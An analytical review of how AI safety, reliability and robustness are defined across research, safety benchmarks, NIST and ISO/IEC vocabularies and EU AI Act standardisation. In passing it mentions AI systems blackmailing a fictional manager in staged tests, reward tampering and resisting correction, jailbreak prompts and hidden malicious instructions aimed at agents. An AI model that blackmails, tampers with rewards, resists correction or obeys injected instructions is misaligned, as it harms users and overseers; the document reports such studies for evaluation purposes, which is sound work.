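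Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, object that a refusal rate treats all kinds of request as equally common. They suggest multiplying by how often people make each kind:

(1 − refusal rate) × (share of all requests that are of this kind)

A model might refuse 99% of requests for abusive messages and 90% of requests for help with a pathogen. If one request in 100 is for abuse and one in 100,000 is for help with a pathogen, the model gives 100 abusive answers and one pathogen answer per million requests. The category with the worse refusal rate accounts for far fewer harmful answers. This calculation leaves out severity, and a single answer about a pathogen could matter more than all the abuse. The calculation also assumes that users phrase their requests much as the testers do.

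### Preventing catastrophe

Other researchers use "safety" mainly for the largest harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which defines the AI safety problem as the possibility that sufficiently advanced systems threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. Researchers cannot estimate the frequency of such an event from past cases, so they test models for dangerous knowledge or skills and for bad behavior in staged situations, such as blackmailing a fictional manager.

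A good result in any of the six senses is compatible with some kinds of harm.

| Sense of safety | What researchers measure | Harm that a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk and uncertainty | Worst shortfall across possible conditions | Harm under conditions that nobody listed |
| Well-specified goals | Gap between the score and the intended result | Harm that the designer intended or accepted |
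| Constraint satisfaction | Average cost and number of violations | Harm to which nobody assigned a cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy on altered or unfamiliar data | Harm done with correct answers |
| Refusal | Share of harmful requests refused | Harm from ordinary requests |
| No catastrophe | Dangerous skills, behaviour in staged situations | Smaller harms, and skills that the test did not bring out |

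### What the surveys counted

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied what peer-reviewed AI safety research is about. On 1 November 2023 they searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave a need for safe AI as a motive and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

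In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, followed by poor monitoring and misspecified systems. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included papers on machines that tamper with their rewards or resist correction, and on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary technological safety, and that people are wrong to associate it mainly with existential risk.

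Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms favour that conclusion. They included "robust", which was bound to return many papers on robustness, although requiring a safety motive will have removed some. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the survey also left out most preprints and the online forums where many researchers discuss catastrophe. It therefore shows that a large literature on everyday failures exists, but not what share of all AI safety research it makes up. An earlier quantitative survey, *AI safety* (2020), defined the field differently, including AI ethics and AI policy.

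Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 tested only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Engineers calculate risk from both probability and severity, so most of these benchmarks lack the information about severity that an engineer would need.

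Even the pass or fail labels in safety benchmarks are often doubtful. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that 94% of 210 safety benchmarks disclosed uncertainty about their labels, and points out that what counts as safe depends on values and context. Competent people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, though they seldom disagree about whether a sum is correct.

### Do safety scores just track capability?

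A more capable model might score well on a safety benchmark simply because it understands the questions better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this with 26 chat models. They rescaled the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exams, so that each benchmark counted equally. They then calculated the weighted sum of these results that best captures the differences between models, known as the first principal component. They used this sum, which accounted for 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score.

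Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
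| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

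About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In half of its questions, the text states the answer, so a model that reads well will get them right. The test's creators included these questions for contrast, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported the results as a safety measure.

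They found the same problem with the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to measure predictability in their overall reliability score for agents. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on a knowledge test, because it rewards correct answers as well as confidence that matches how often the model is right. A measure of calibration alone correlated at only 0.20. Part of any improvement in the agents' predictability score may therefore come from better accuracy.

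Ren and colleagues define AI safety as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capability. This helps a funder who wants to pay for work that would not happen anyway, but it is a strange definition for a hospital, where patients are safer if larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, whatever caused the improvement. Under this definition, a property would also stop counting as safety once ordinary progress started to improve it. A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability is poor evidence of *extra* work on safety, but the property it measures may still be harmful to neglect.

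A later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that whether a safety benchmark's scores track general knowledge can depend on the scoring formula. It ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each "safe" or "unsafe". The official score, F1, which combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label, had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard knowledge test. The share of harmless records that the model labeled "safe" had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test.

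F1 has a worse flaw here. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program would score 0.69 without reading the records. Five of the 21 models that gave enough valid answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. But it resisted only about a third of the hidden malicious instructions in another test, and on R-Judge it recognized only 4% of harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues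 do not expect tests of different behaviour to give matching results, and they argue that a developer cannot use one score as a substitute for another.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by concept. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of bias, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. Weak agreement might mean that some tests are bad or that their designers had different but reasonable ideas of bias, and in both cases a buyer learns little from the label alone.

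*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into a single score that readers commonly take as a measure of a model's safety. If the five benchmarks don't measure the same thing, it is unclear what a higher average indicates about a model.

### Is an aligned system a safe one?

Khlaaf distinguishes safety requirements from system requirements, which express what the makers want. She considers value alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values, a kind of system requirement. She argues that developers who treat alignment as safety can avoid responsibility for harm by showing that the system does what they intended.

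Her example is an automated car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the automated car is doing 10 metres per second and another car is coming up in the next lane at 15. If the automated car pulls in 5 metres ahead, the driver behind has to brake at

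5² / (2 × 5) = 2.5 metres per second squared

to avoid a collision, even with instant reactions. The automated car has reached the correct lane, as its makers wanted, but it has broken the safety requirement. With a gap of 10 metres the figure is 1.25, and the move is allowed.

An alignment researcher could reply that nobody wants a car to cut other drivers off, so a properly aligned car would wait for the larger gap. Khlaaf anticipates this objection. She says developers still need a risk assessment even if they make preventing harm one of a system's goals, because well-intentioned specifications have harmful consequences that nobody foresaw. Alignment with everything people value may imply safety, but a developer cannot show that a car is aligned in this way without looking for hazards such as the 5-metre gap.

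Other parts of her argument are weaker. She calls measures of alignment subjective, but safety also depends on values, since ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to the values of society. She says alignment should not count as part of safety, but a system that departs from its makers' intentions can hurt people, so evidence that it will follow those intentions belongs in a safety case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also doesn't fit her description well. Its cleaning robot can cause harm by doing what its specification rewards, and she accuses the field of ignoring that kind of harm. Her criticism applies better to a developer who tests whether a chatbot follows company policy and then calls it safe.

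### Altered words and military risk

Khlaaf and Myers West call this change of meaning "safety revisionism" and believe it has consequences in defence. Their examples besides "safety" include red-teaming and safety cases. Red-teaming in cybersecurity is a staged attack that tests how well an organization detects and responds to intruders, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing threshold, and they object that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses safety cases to define the thresholds.

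Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a military official who sees these familiar terms may assume that an AI system has met established defence standards, and may approve one that has not. Their main institutional example is Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for military use. They say the task force evaluated the models' general capabilities instead of starting from the department's traditional safety practices. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation.

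This example shows a choice of method. To show that the altered vocabulary also lowered a risk threshold, we would need evidence that the department replaced a limit with a laxer one and that an official accepted the change because of the words. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe strong pressure to adopt AI before China does, which could have led to the same choice whatever anyone meant by "safety". They accept that capability evaluations can be useful when combined with systematic safety thinking. Anyone analysing the hazards of a military chatbot, for example, would need to know what it can do.

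Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing about how the word "safety" has lost standing. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but that building things such as reliable power plants would. They point out that engineers developed safety methods to make critical systems like power plants dependable. Vance's contrast makes sense only if he means something different by "safety" than a power plant engineer does.

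### Can a model be safe by itself?

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, by 96 experts, defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs" and gave dangerous information, malicious use and damaging malfunctions as examples. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the report, Dobbe (2025) follows Leveson in treating safety as a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and rules, rather than of its outputs. A facial recognition program can be highly accurate and still help a government persecute a minority. Conversely, weather models make mistakes, but aviation copes with them because crews receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

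Dobbe accuses the report of mistaking reliability for safety, citing its conclusion that no current method can "reliably prevent" even overtly unsafe outputs. That sentence does not support the charge, because "reliably" describes the method of prevention. A railway engineer could say that no existing lock reliably prevents a door from opening without believing that reliable doors are enough to make a railway safe. Dobbe is right that the report's definition focuses on outputs, and most of the remedies it discusses do too. But its list of risks is much broader, including job losses, environmental damage and market concentration. He also credits the report with recommending system safety methods, but regrets that the executive summary leaves this out.

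Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can assess safety without knowing the use. Car engineers have a partial answer. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which car it will go into, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker has to check that they hold. Dobbe's principle still applies, because the part is not safe by itself, but the supplier can provide useful evidence. A model developer could do the same for a few stated uses, but hardly for everything people do with a chatbot.

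### A field defined by its aim

To unite the factions, Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Their definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as on catastrophe.

They reject a definition limited to future catastrophes because it excludes much of what AI safety researchers do, such as experiments on the robustness of existing models. The definition also separates problems that have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in its training data.

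They also reject a definition that requires the methods of safety engineering, because it would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. Dobbe's version of system safety is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it covers management, licensing and the effects of the legal system, and so could include a licensing scheme. The theoretical work on power-seeking is a better example of what would be excluded, although an engineer might accept some of it as an early stage of identifying hazards.

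Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that their definition would reduce harm, because researchers and governments would judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Their comparison nearly guarantees this conclusion, since it sets a community that chooses projects on that basis against communities that restrict the choice. Real communities also benefit from specializing, so a cancer institute that ignores heart disease may still save more lives than it would by studying every disease.

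Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field by what its members are trying to do, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a state of a product. A project can therefore belong to AI safety even if it fails completely, and a company that employs hundreds of safety researchers can still sell a dangerous product.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition conflicts more directly with the one Ren and colleagues propose. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count it as AI safety because it aims to prevent harm. Ren and colleagues found that two benchmarks commonly used for it correlated with capability at 0.78 and 0.89, and they argue that much of this work is capability research labeled as safety research.

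## Do official vocabularies agree on how the three words relate?

Standards bodies publish vocabularies so that a buyer and a supplier who have never met can use a word in the same way. Several now define reliability, robustness or safety for AI, but they differ on some of the definitions and on which word includes which.

Most of the official vocabularies come from a joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020) surveys threats to AI systems and ways to reduce them. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022) covers information technology in general. TR 24029-1 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, which lists the qualities a tester should look for in an AI system. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) contains the definitions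 from a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk, and takes most of them from TS 5723.

TS 5723 takes its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's general vocabulary for AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) adapts its definition of an AI system from the same standard and from a recommendation by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

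| Document | Word | Short definition | Where the word belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Reliability | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Part of trustworthiness |
| | Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk | Part of trustworthiness |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness | Keeps its level of performance under any circumstances | The subject of the document |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Reliability | Performs as required for a stated time under stated conditions | Part of trustworthiness |
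| | Robustness | Keeps its level of performance under a variety of circumstances | Part of trustworthiness |
| | Safety | Under defined conditions, does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Part of trustworthiness |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Robustness | Withstands threats such as unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data | Part of reliability |
| NIST framework | Reliability | As in TS 5723 | Under "valid and reliable" |
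| | Robustness | As in TS 5723, plus limiting harm in unexpected settings | Under "valid and reliable" |
| | Safety | As in TS 5723 | A heading of its own |

NIST quotes the definitions from TS 5723. That document defines some words more than once, for use in different fields, so it has two entries for reliability. NIST quotes only one of them.

TS 5723 lists robustness, reliability and safety as three of 15 characteristics of trustworthiness, which it defines as meeting people's expectations in a verifiable way. TR 24028 defines trustworthiness in the same words, but its list has 12 characteristics and leaves out robustness. Both lists are only examples, and TR 24028 does cover robustness elsewhere, in a clause on "reliability, resilience and robustness".

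ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability, as Rabanser and colleagues do for AI agents. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines instead put reliability under "technical robustness and safety". NIST groups the two words under one heading but describes robustness as contributing to *validity*, meaning that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. A supplier who has to prove reliability would need robustness tests under ISO/IEC 25059 but could leave them out under TS 5723, provided the system works under the stated conditions.

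### Borrowed parts that do not fit

TR 24028 takes its definition of reliability from a vocabulary for information security, and the definition doesn't mention time or conditions. A smoke alarm might work perfectly until its battery runs out after three months. Its behaviour during those months is consistent and intended, so nothing in that definition makes it unreliable. Under TS 5723, the alarm is unreliable if it is required to work for a year without failure.

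TR 24028 takes its definitions of safety and risk from sources that use the word "risk" differently. ISO/IEC copied the definition of safety from Guide 51, in which risk always means a risk of harm. But the safety entry cross-refers to a definition of risk from ISO 31000, a standard on risk management for organizations. That definition is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives can be of any kind. Read literally, the two entries make a film recommender unsafe if it might miss its owner's sales target by an intolerable margin. The committee surely did not intend this, and a sensible reader will use the meaning from Guide 51 instead.

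### Any circumstances, or a variety of them

Let P₀ be a system's normal level of performance and P(c) its performance in circumstances c. Both definitions of robustness require

P(c) ≥ P₀

but TR 24029-1 requires it for every possible c, and TS 5723 only for every c in some varied set.

In the IIHS night tests, the Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run as clothing and lighting varied. That makes it robust under TS 5723, but the one collision disqualifies it under TR 24029-1.

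Every other car would fail the stricter definition too, because mud on the camera also counts as a circumstance. The committee does not seem to have meant the phrase literally. Tamponi and colleagues cite the same report for the point that a model may cope well with different data from its own field but fail completely on data from an unrelated one. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to add limits to it, and two people may add different ones.

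TS 5723 has the opposite weakness. It does not specify how many circumstances make a variety, or who chooses them. A carmaker could test its pedestrian detector on people in ten colours of overcoat, all at noon, and call the detector robust. Neither definition gives a tolerance, so if rain is one of the circumstances, a detector whose recall falls from 95% to 94% in rain is strictly not robust under either. NIST recommends human judgement for choosing metrics and thresholds, which is reasonable for a framework that covers every industry, but it means two companies can follow the framework faithfully and set different thresholds for the same product.

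### Driving after sunset

The definition of safety that NIST quotes applies only under "defined conditions". SMIRK's designers excluded darkness from its operating conditions. If a driver left the system on after sunset and it began to brake hard for shadows, SMIRK could still count as safe under this definition, because the danger would arise outside the conditions its designers defined.

The answer would be different under TR 24028, which uses Guide 51's definition of safety. That definition is not limited to defined conditions, and Guide 51 says designers should allow for predictable misuse. Forgetting to switch off a driving aid at sunset is very predictable, so the car would be unsafe if the resulting risk was intolerable.

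NIST covers the case of the driver in the dark mostly under robustness. Its framework adds to the ISO/IEC definition that a robust system should perform in ways that "minimize potential harms to people" when it operates in an unexpected setting. Safety then covers harm under the defined conditions, while robustness covers harm outside them. The division is not strict, since NIST's safety advice also recommends monitoring a system in use and being able to shut it down. But a buyer who asks a supplier only for evidence of safety, as NIST defines it, may get no evidence about what happens at night.

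NIST's addition can also change whether a system counts as robust. A version of SMIRK that switched itself off at dusk and warned the driver would fail the TS 5723 definition, because it would stop detecting pedestrians and so would not maintain its level of performance. It may still satisfy NIST's extra requirement if ghost braking in the dark would have hurt more people than the system would have saved. An engineer would have to estimate both kinds of harm to find out, so judging robustness would require a safety analysis.

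NIST changed its definition of safety while writing its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The second draft (2022) quotes TS 5723 as defining a safe system as one that does not "cause physical or psychological harm" or endanger life, health, property or the environment. The final version cites the same edition of TS 5723 but omits the words about physical and psychological harm. A chatbot that leaves a user severely distressed is unsafe under the draft definition, but whether it is unsafe under the final one depends on whether "health" includes mental health.

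The draft also described reliability as a goal for the correct operation of the *model*, but the final version refers to the *AI system*. If a good network receives bad images from a loose camera, the model may be reliable but the system isn't. This change brought NIST closer to the engineers, who judge the whole system.

### Generalizing, rejecting and resisting

NIST heads its definition "robustness or generalizability". The draft was more explicit and described systems that do not generalize beyond their training data as "not robust". This usage is natural for a machine learning researcher who studies how models perform in new hospitals or countries, but it fits other kinds of robustness badly. A software engineer would call a hotel's booking site robust if it rejects the date 31 February, although the site has not generalized anything. ISO/IEC 25059 covers this case because its list of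 threats includes invalid data, along with outside interference and environmental conditions.

Official documents disagree on whether adversarial examples are a problem of robustness or of security. According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 25059 treats adversarial data as a threat to robustness. NIST lists adversarial examples as a common security concern, together with data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data) and the theft of models. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also treats such attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Suppose a detector works in fog and in new cities, but a patterned sticker on a coat makes it miss the wearer. A tester who follows ISO/IEC 25059 would record a weakness in robustness. One who follows NIST could rate the detector fully robust and record a weakness in security.

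ISO and the IEC are not consistent about this themselves. TR 24028 lists adversarial attacks among the security threats specific to AI, but it defines security as the degree to which a system protects information and data so that everyone has only the access appropriate to them. The person in the patterned coat gains no access to any data, so the attack falls outside the document's own definition of security.

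NIST's section on security and resilience contains a similar overlap. The draft described resilience as the ability to withstand adversarial attacks or, more generally, unexpected changes in a system's environment or use. The final version replaces the attacks with "unexpected adverse events" and keeps the unexpected changes. A delivery robot that copes with its first snowstorm could therefore be called robust, because snow is an unexpected setting, or resilient, because snow is an unexpected change. NIST also writes that security includes resilience. Taken literally, this means that a robot that cannot cope with snow falls short on security, even if nobody has ever attacked it.

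### "Valid and reliable" in other documents

NIST's August 2022 draft included a table that matched its own terms with those in the OECD's recommendation on AI, the European Commission's proposed AI Act, and Executive Order 13960, which concerns the US government's own use of AI. Three of the table's seven rows are relevant to this section.

| NIST draft | OECD | Proposed AI Act | Executive Order 13960 |
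|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Robustness | Technical robustness | Has a purpose and performs well; accurate, reliable and effective; under regular monitoring |
| Safe | Safety | Safety | Safe |
| Secure and resilient | Security | Security and resilience | Secure and resilient |

The word "safe" hardly changes from column to column, although the documents may mean different things by it. "Reliable" becomes "robustness" in the OECD and EU columns. Suppose an American company has shown that its pump controller has a 99% chance of running for 1,000 hours under normal conditions, which is evidence for "valid and reliable". An employee who used the table to find the European equivalent might file this evidence under technical robustness, but a test under normal conditions does not show how the controller behaves when conditions change.

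That mistake is possible but undocumented. NIST did not present the terms as synonyms, and it warned in the same draft that the framework is "not a compliance mechanism". A reviewer from the consultancy Avanade annotated the copy of the draft on NIST's website. The reviewer objected to several terms, and called "privacy-enhanced" illogical in a note on the page with the table, but did not comment on the robustness row.

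NIST dropped the table from the final framework of January 2023 and moved the comparison to a separate document, NIST's *Crosswalk*. The new version is clearer that robustness is only one part of "valid and reliable": it adds that the category includes accuracy and robustness, and it changes the entry for the proposed AI Act to "Robustness; Validation; Accuracy". It also has a new column for the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The crosswalk is still labelled "Draft for Comment", and NIST's list of such comparisons, *Crosswalk Documents*, still describes it as covering the *proposed* AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

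### A glossary that does not choose

NIST also built a glossary to accompany the framework. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the glossary defines 511 terms and that 218 of them, or 43%, have at least two definitions. After early feedback, the team allowed up to five definitions for each term and added a separate column for legal ones.

They drew on standards, textbooks and research papers in fields from statistics to law, as well as dictionaries, news articles and websites. Where they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar one. Their stated goal was to make people aware of the several meanings in use, "not to declare one specific meaning".

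This is a defensible goal. If a committee had picked one meaning of "robust", it would have overruled either the statisticians or the software engineers, and the overruled group would have kept its own meaning in its textbooks. An engineer who looks up a word and finds several definitions at least learns to ask colleagues which one they mean. But if a contract promises reliability "as defined in the NIST glossary", the parties could disagree about which definition applies.

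The 43% figure does not measure how many terms are ambiguous. Two definitions of a term may differ only in wording, and a term with only one definition may have others that Atherton and colleagues did not find. They added some definitions because a term had several meanings, but they also wanted to cover a wide range of sources.

### Paying to read a definition

ISO and the IEC sell most of their standards. One reseller's free sample of TS 5723 ends at "privacy" in the alphabetical list of characteristics, so it omits the entries for reliability, robustness and safety. The free sample of TR 24028 includes all the relevant definitions, but not the later clauses on how to make a system reliable or test its robustness.

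Tamponi and colleagues argue that restricted access leads researchers to use other definitions of robustness. Among their examples, one group defines it as a model's insensitivity to miscalculations of its own parameters. Another, working on text, uses the largest distance within which replacing words does not change the model's answer. A tester could not use either group's results to determine whether a system is robust in the sense of TR 24029-1.

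The price of standards is probably only part of the explanation. Szegedy and colleagues published their work on adversarial examples in 2013, and Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness in 2019, before any of the ISO/IEC documents in the table above existed. Researchers also need definitions that they can calculate, which a phrase like "a variety of circumstances" does not give them. ISO and the IEC maintain online databases of terms, so a researcher who only wants a definition may be able to find it without buying the document. NIST's draft, for example, linked its quotations from TS 5723 to the ISO database. Free access to the full documents would help more with their guidance on testing, which a short definition cannot replace.

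### Revisions under way

In August 2026 NIST said it was still revising its framework, so the 2023 definitions remained in place. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these instructions concerns the definitions of reliability, robustness or safety.

NIST has changed other parts of its vocabulary faster. Its main page on AI, last modified on 30 September 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

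On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. It also includes a glossary of security terms. It therefore treats attacks as a security matter, as the 2023 framework does. Unlike the earlier glossary, it is meant to establish "a common language" for its field, and NIST is accepting comments on it until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

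The draft refers throughout to "SI systems", short for super intelligence, but its keywords include "chatbot" and "large language model". AI safety researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than any human, so some could easily conclude from the new name that the draft does not apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

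## Can a claim change meaning between a standard and a law?

A definition in a voluntary standard is not legally binding by itself, but it can gain legal force when a law refers to the standard. Its readers then include officials and judges as well as engineers. The EU has long used a fixed procedure for this with products such as toys and lifts, and now applies it to AI.

### From a request to a presumption

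The procedure begins when the European Commission sends the standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements for which it wants standards. For the AI Act, it sent one in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies. The request lists ten subjects, three of which are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU had not yet adopted the Act, so the Commission later revised the request to match the final text.

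The joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. More than 1,000 experts contribute, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Commission staff attend the meetings but do not draft. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the verbs in a standard have fixed meanings: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An annex matches clauses of the standard to provisions of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the matches.

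National standards bodies normally comment on a draft and later vote on it formally. The AI standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to publish several without the formal vote if the comment round went well, and to leave some comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure".

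A standard has no legal effect when CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the standard is then presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the system does not comply. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the maker still has a duty to comply with the law. An authority can therefore act against a maker that followed every clause of the standard.

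The standard can also affect who checks the product. Under Article 43 of the Act, a maker of a remote biometric identification system may assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, an independent body must assess it.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI standard to complete the procedure. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's citation appeared on 14 October. A company that followed the standard in September had some useful evidence for a regulator, and by November the same paperwork gave it a legal presumption.

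That presumption concerns the Act's requirements for quality management, not those for accuracy or robustness. EN 18286 requires the provider to identify every requirement that applies to each of its systems and choose a way of meeting them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced the standard with the words "This standard changes everything", but also described it as one part of a broader suite. A hospital that read only the first description might think that a supplier's product meets the whole Act because the supplier complies with EN 18286.

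Outsiders find the drafting hard to follow. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned, among other things, the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent. This matters for vocabulary because the committee's experts choose which meaning of "robust" goes into the text.

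### When the high-risk rules start

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and they missed both deadlines. EU legislators cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Start now |
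|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that Annex I covers, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the Commission originally proposed to link the starting date to the availability of standards and other support. The European Parliament's timeline gives fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, makers will have to comply without them and defend their own interpretation of "robustness" to the authorities. However, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are missing, and these also bring a presumption of conformity.

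### The draft that became a different draft

Anyone looking for the European standard on robustness needs an up-to-date list, because the same draft number has been used for different subjects. At the start of 2026, prEN 18229-2 was the draft on accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), lists it under that title and records that comments closed on 6 January. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the same number for a draft on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Germany's standards institute (DIN), shows that work on accuracy, as Part 4, and separate work on robustness, as Part 5, both began on 4 August.

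| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject at the start of 2026 | Subject since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | Did not exist | Human oversight |
| 4 | Did not exist | Accuracy |
| 5 | Did not exist | Robustness |

The change has not reached every catalogue. DIN's page for Part 2, which lists a draft dated January 2027, still has the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a document on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, has the same summary under the title "Transparency". A robustness engineer who ordered the German draft by its title would probably receive a document on transparency.

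No harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness exists yet, and work on the two new drafts began only 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. Even a finished standard may leave the meaning of "robust" fairly open. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, sets out what the standards should contain. It says that a standard may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system, and should instead give criteria for choosing the measures and define the test conditions.

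Bisconti and Galisai similarly argue that a general standard cannot set one miss rate for both content moderation and medical diagnosis, because a rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in diagnosis. They propose that general standards describe families of tests and that separate profiles for medicine, railways and other sectors set the limits. They would also define "reproducible" for AI as giving stable measurements under controlled variation, because two runs of the same model may produce different outputs.

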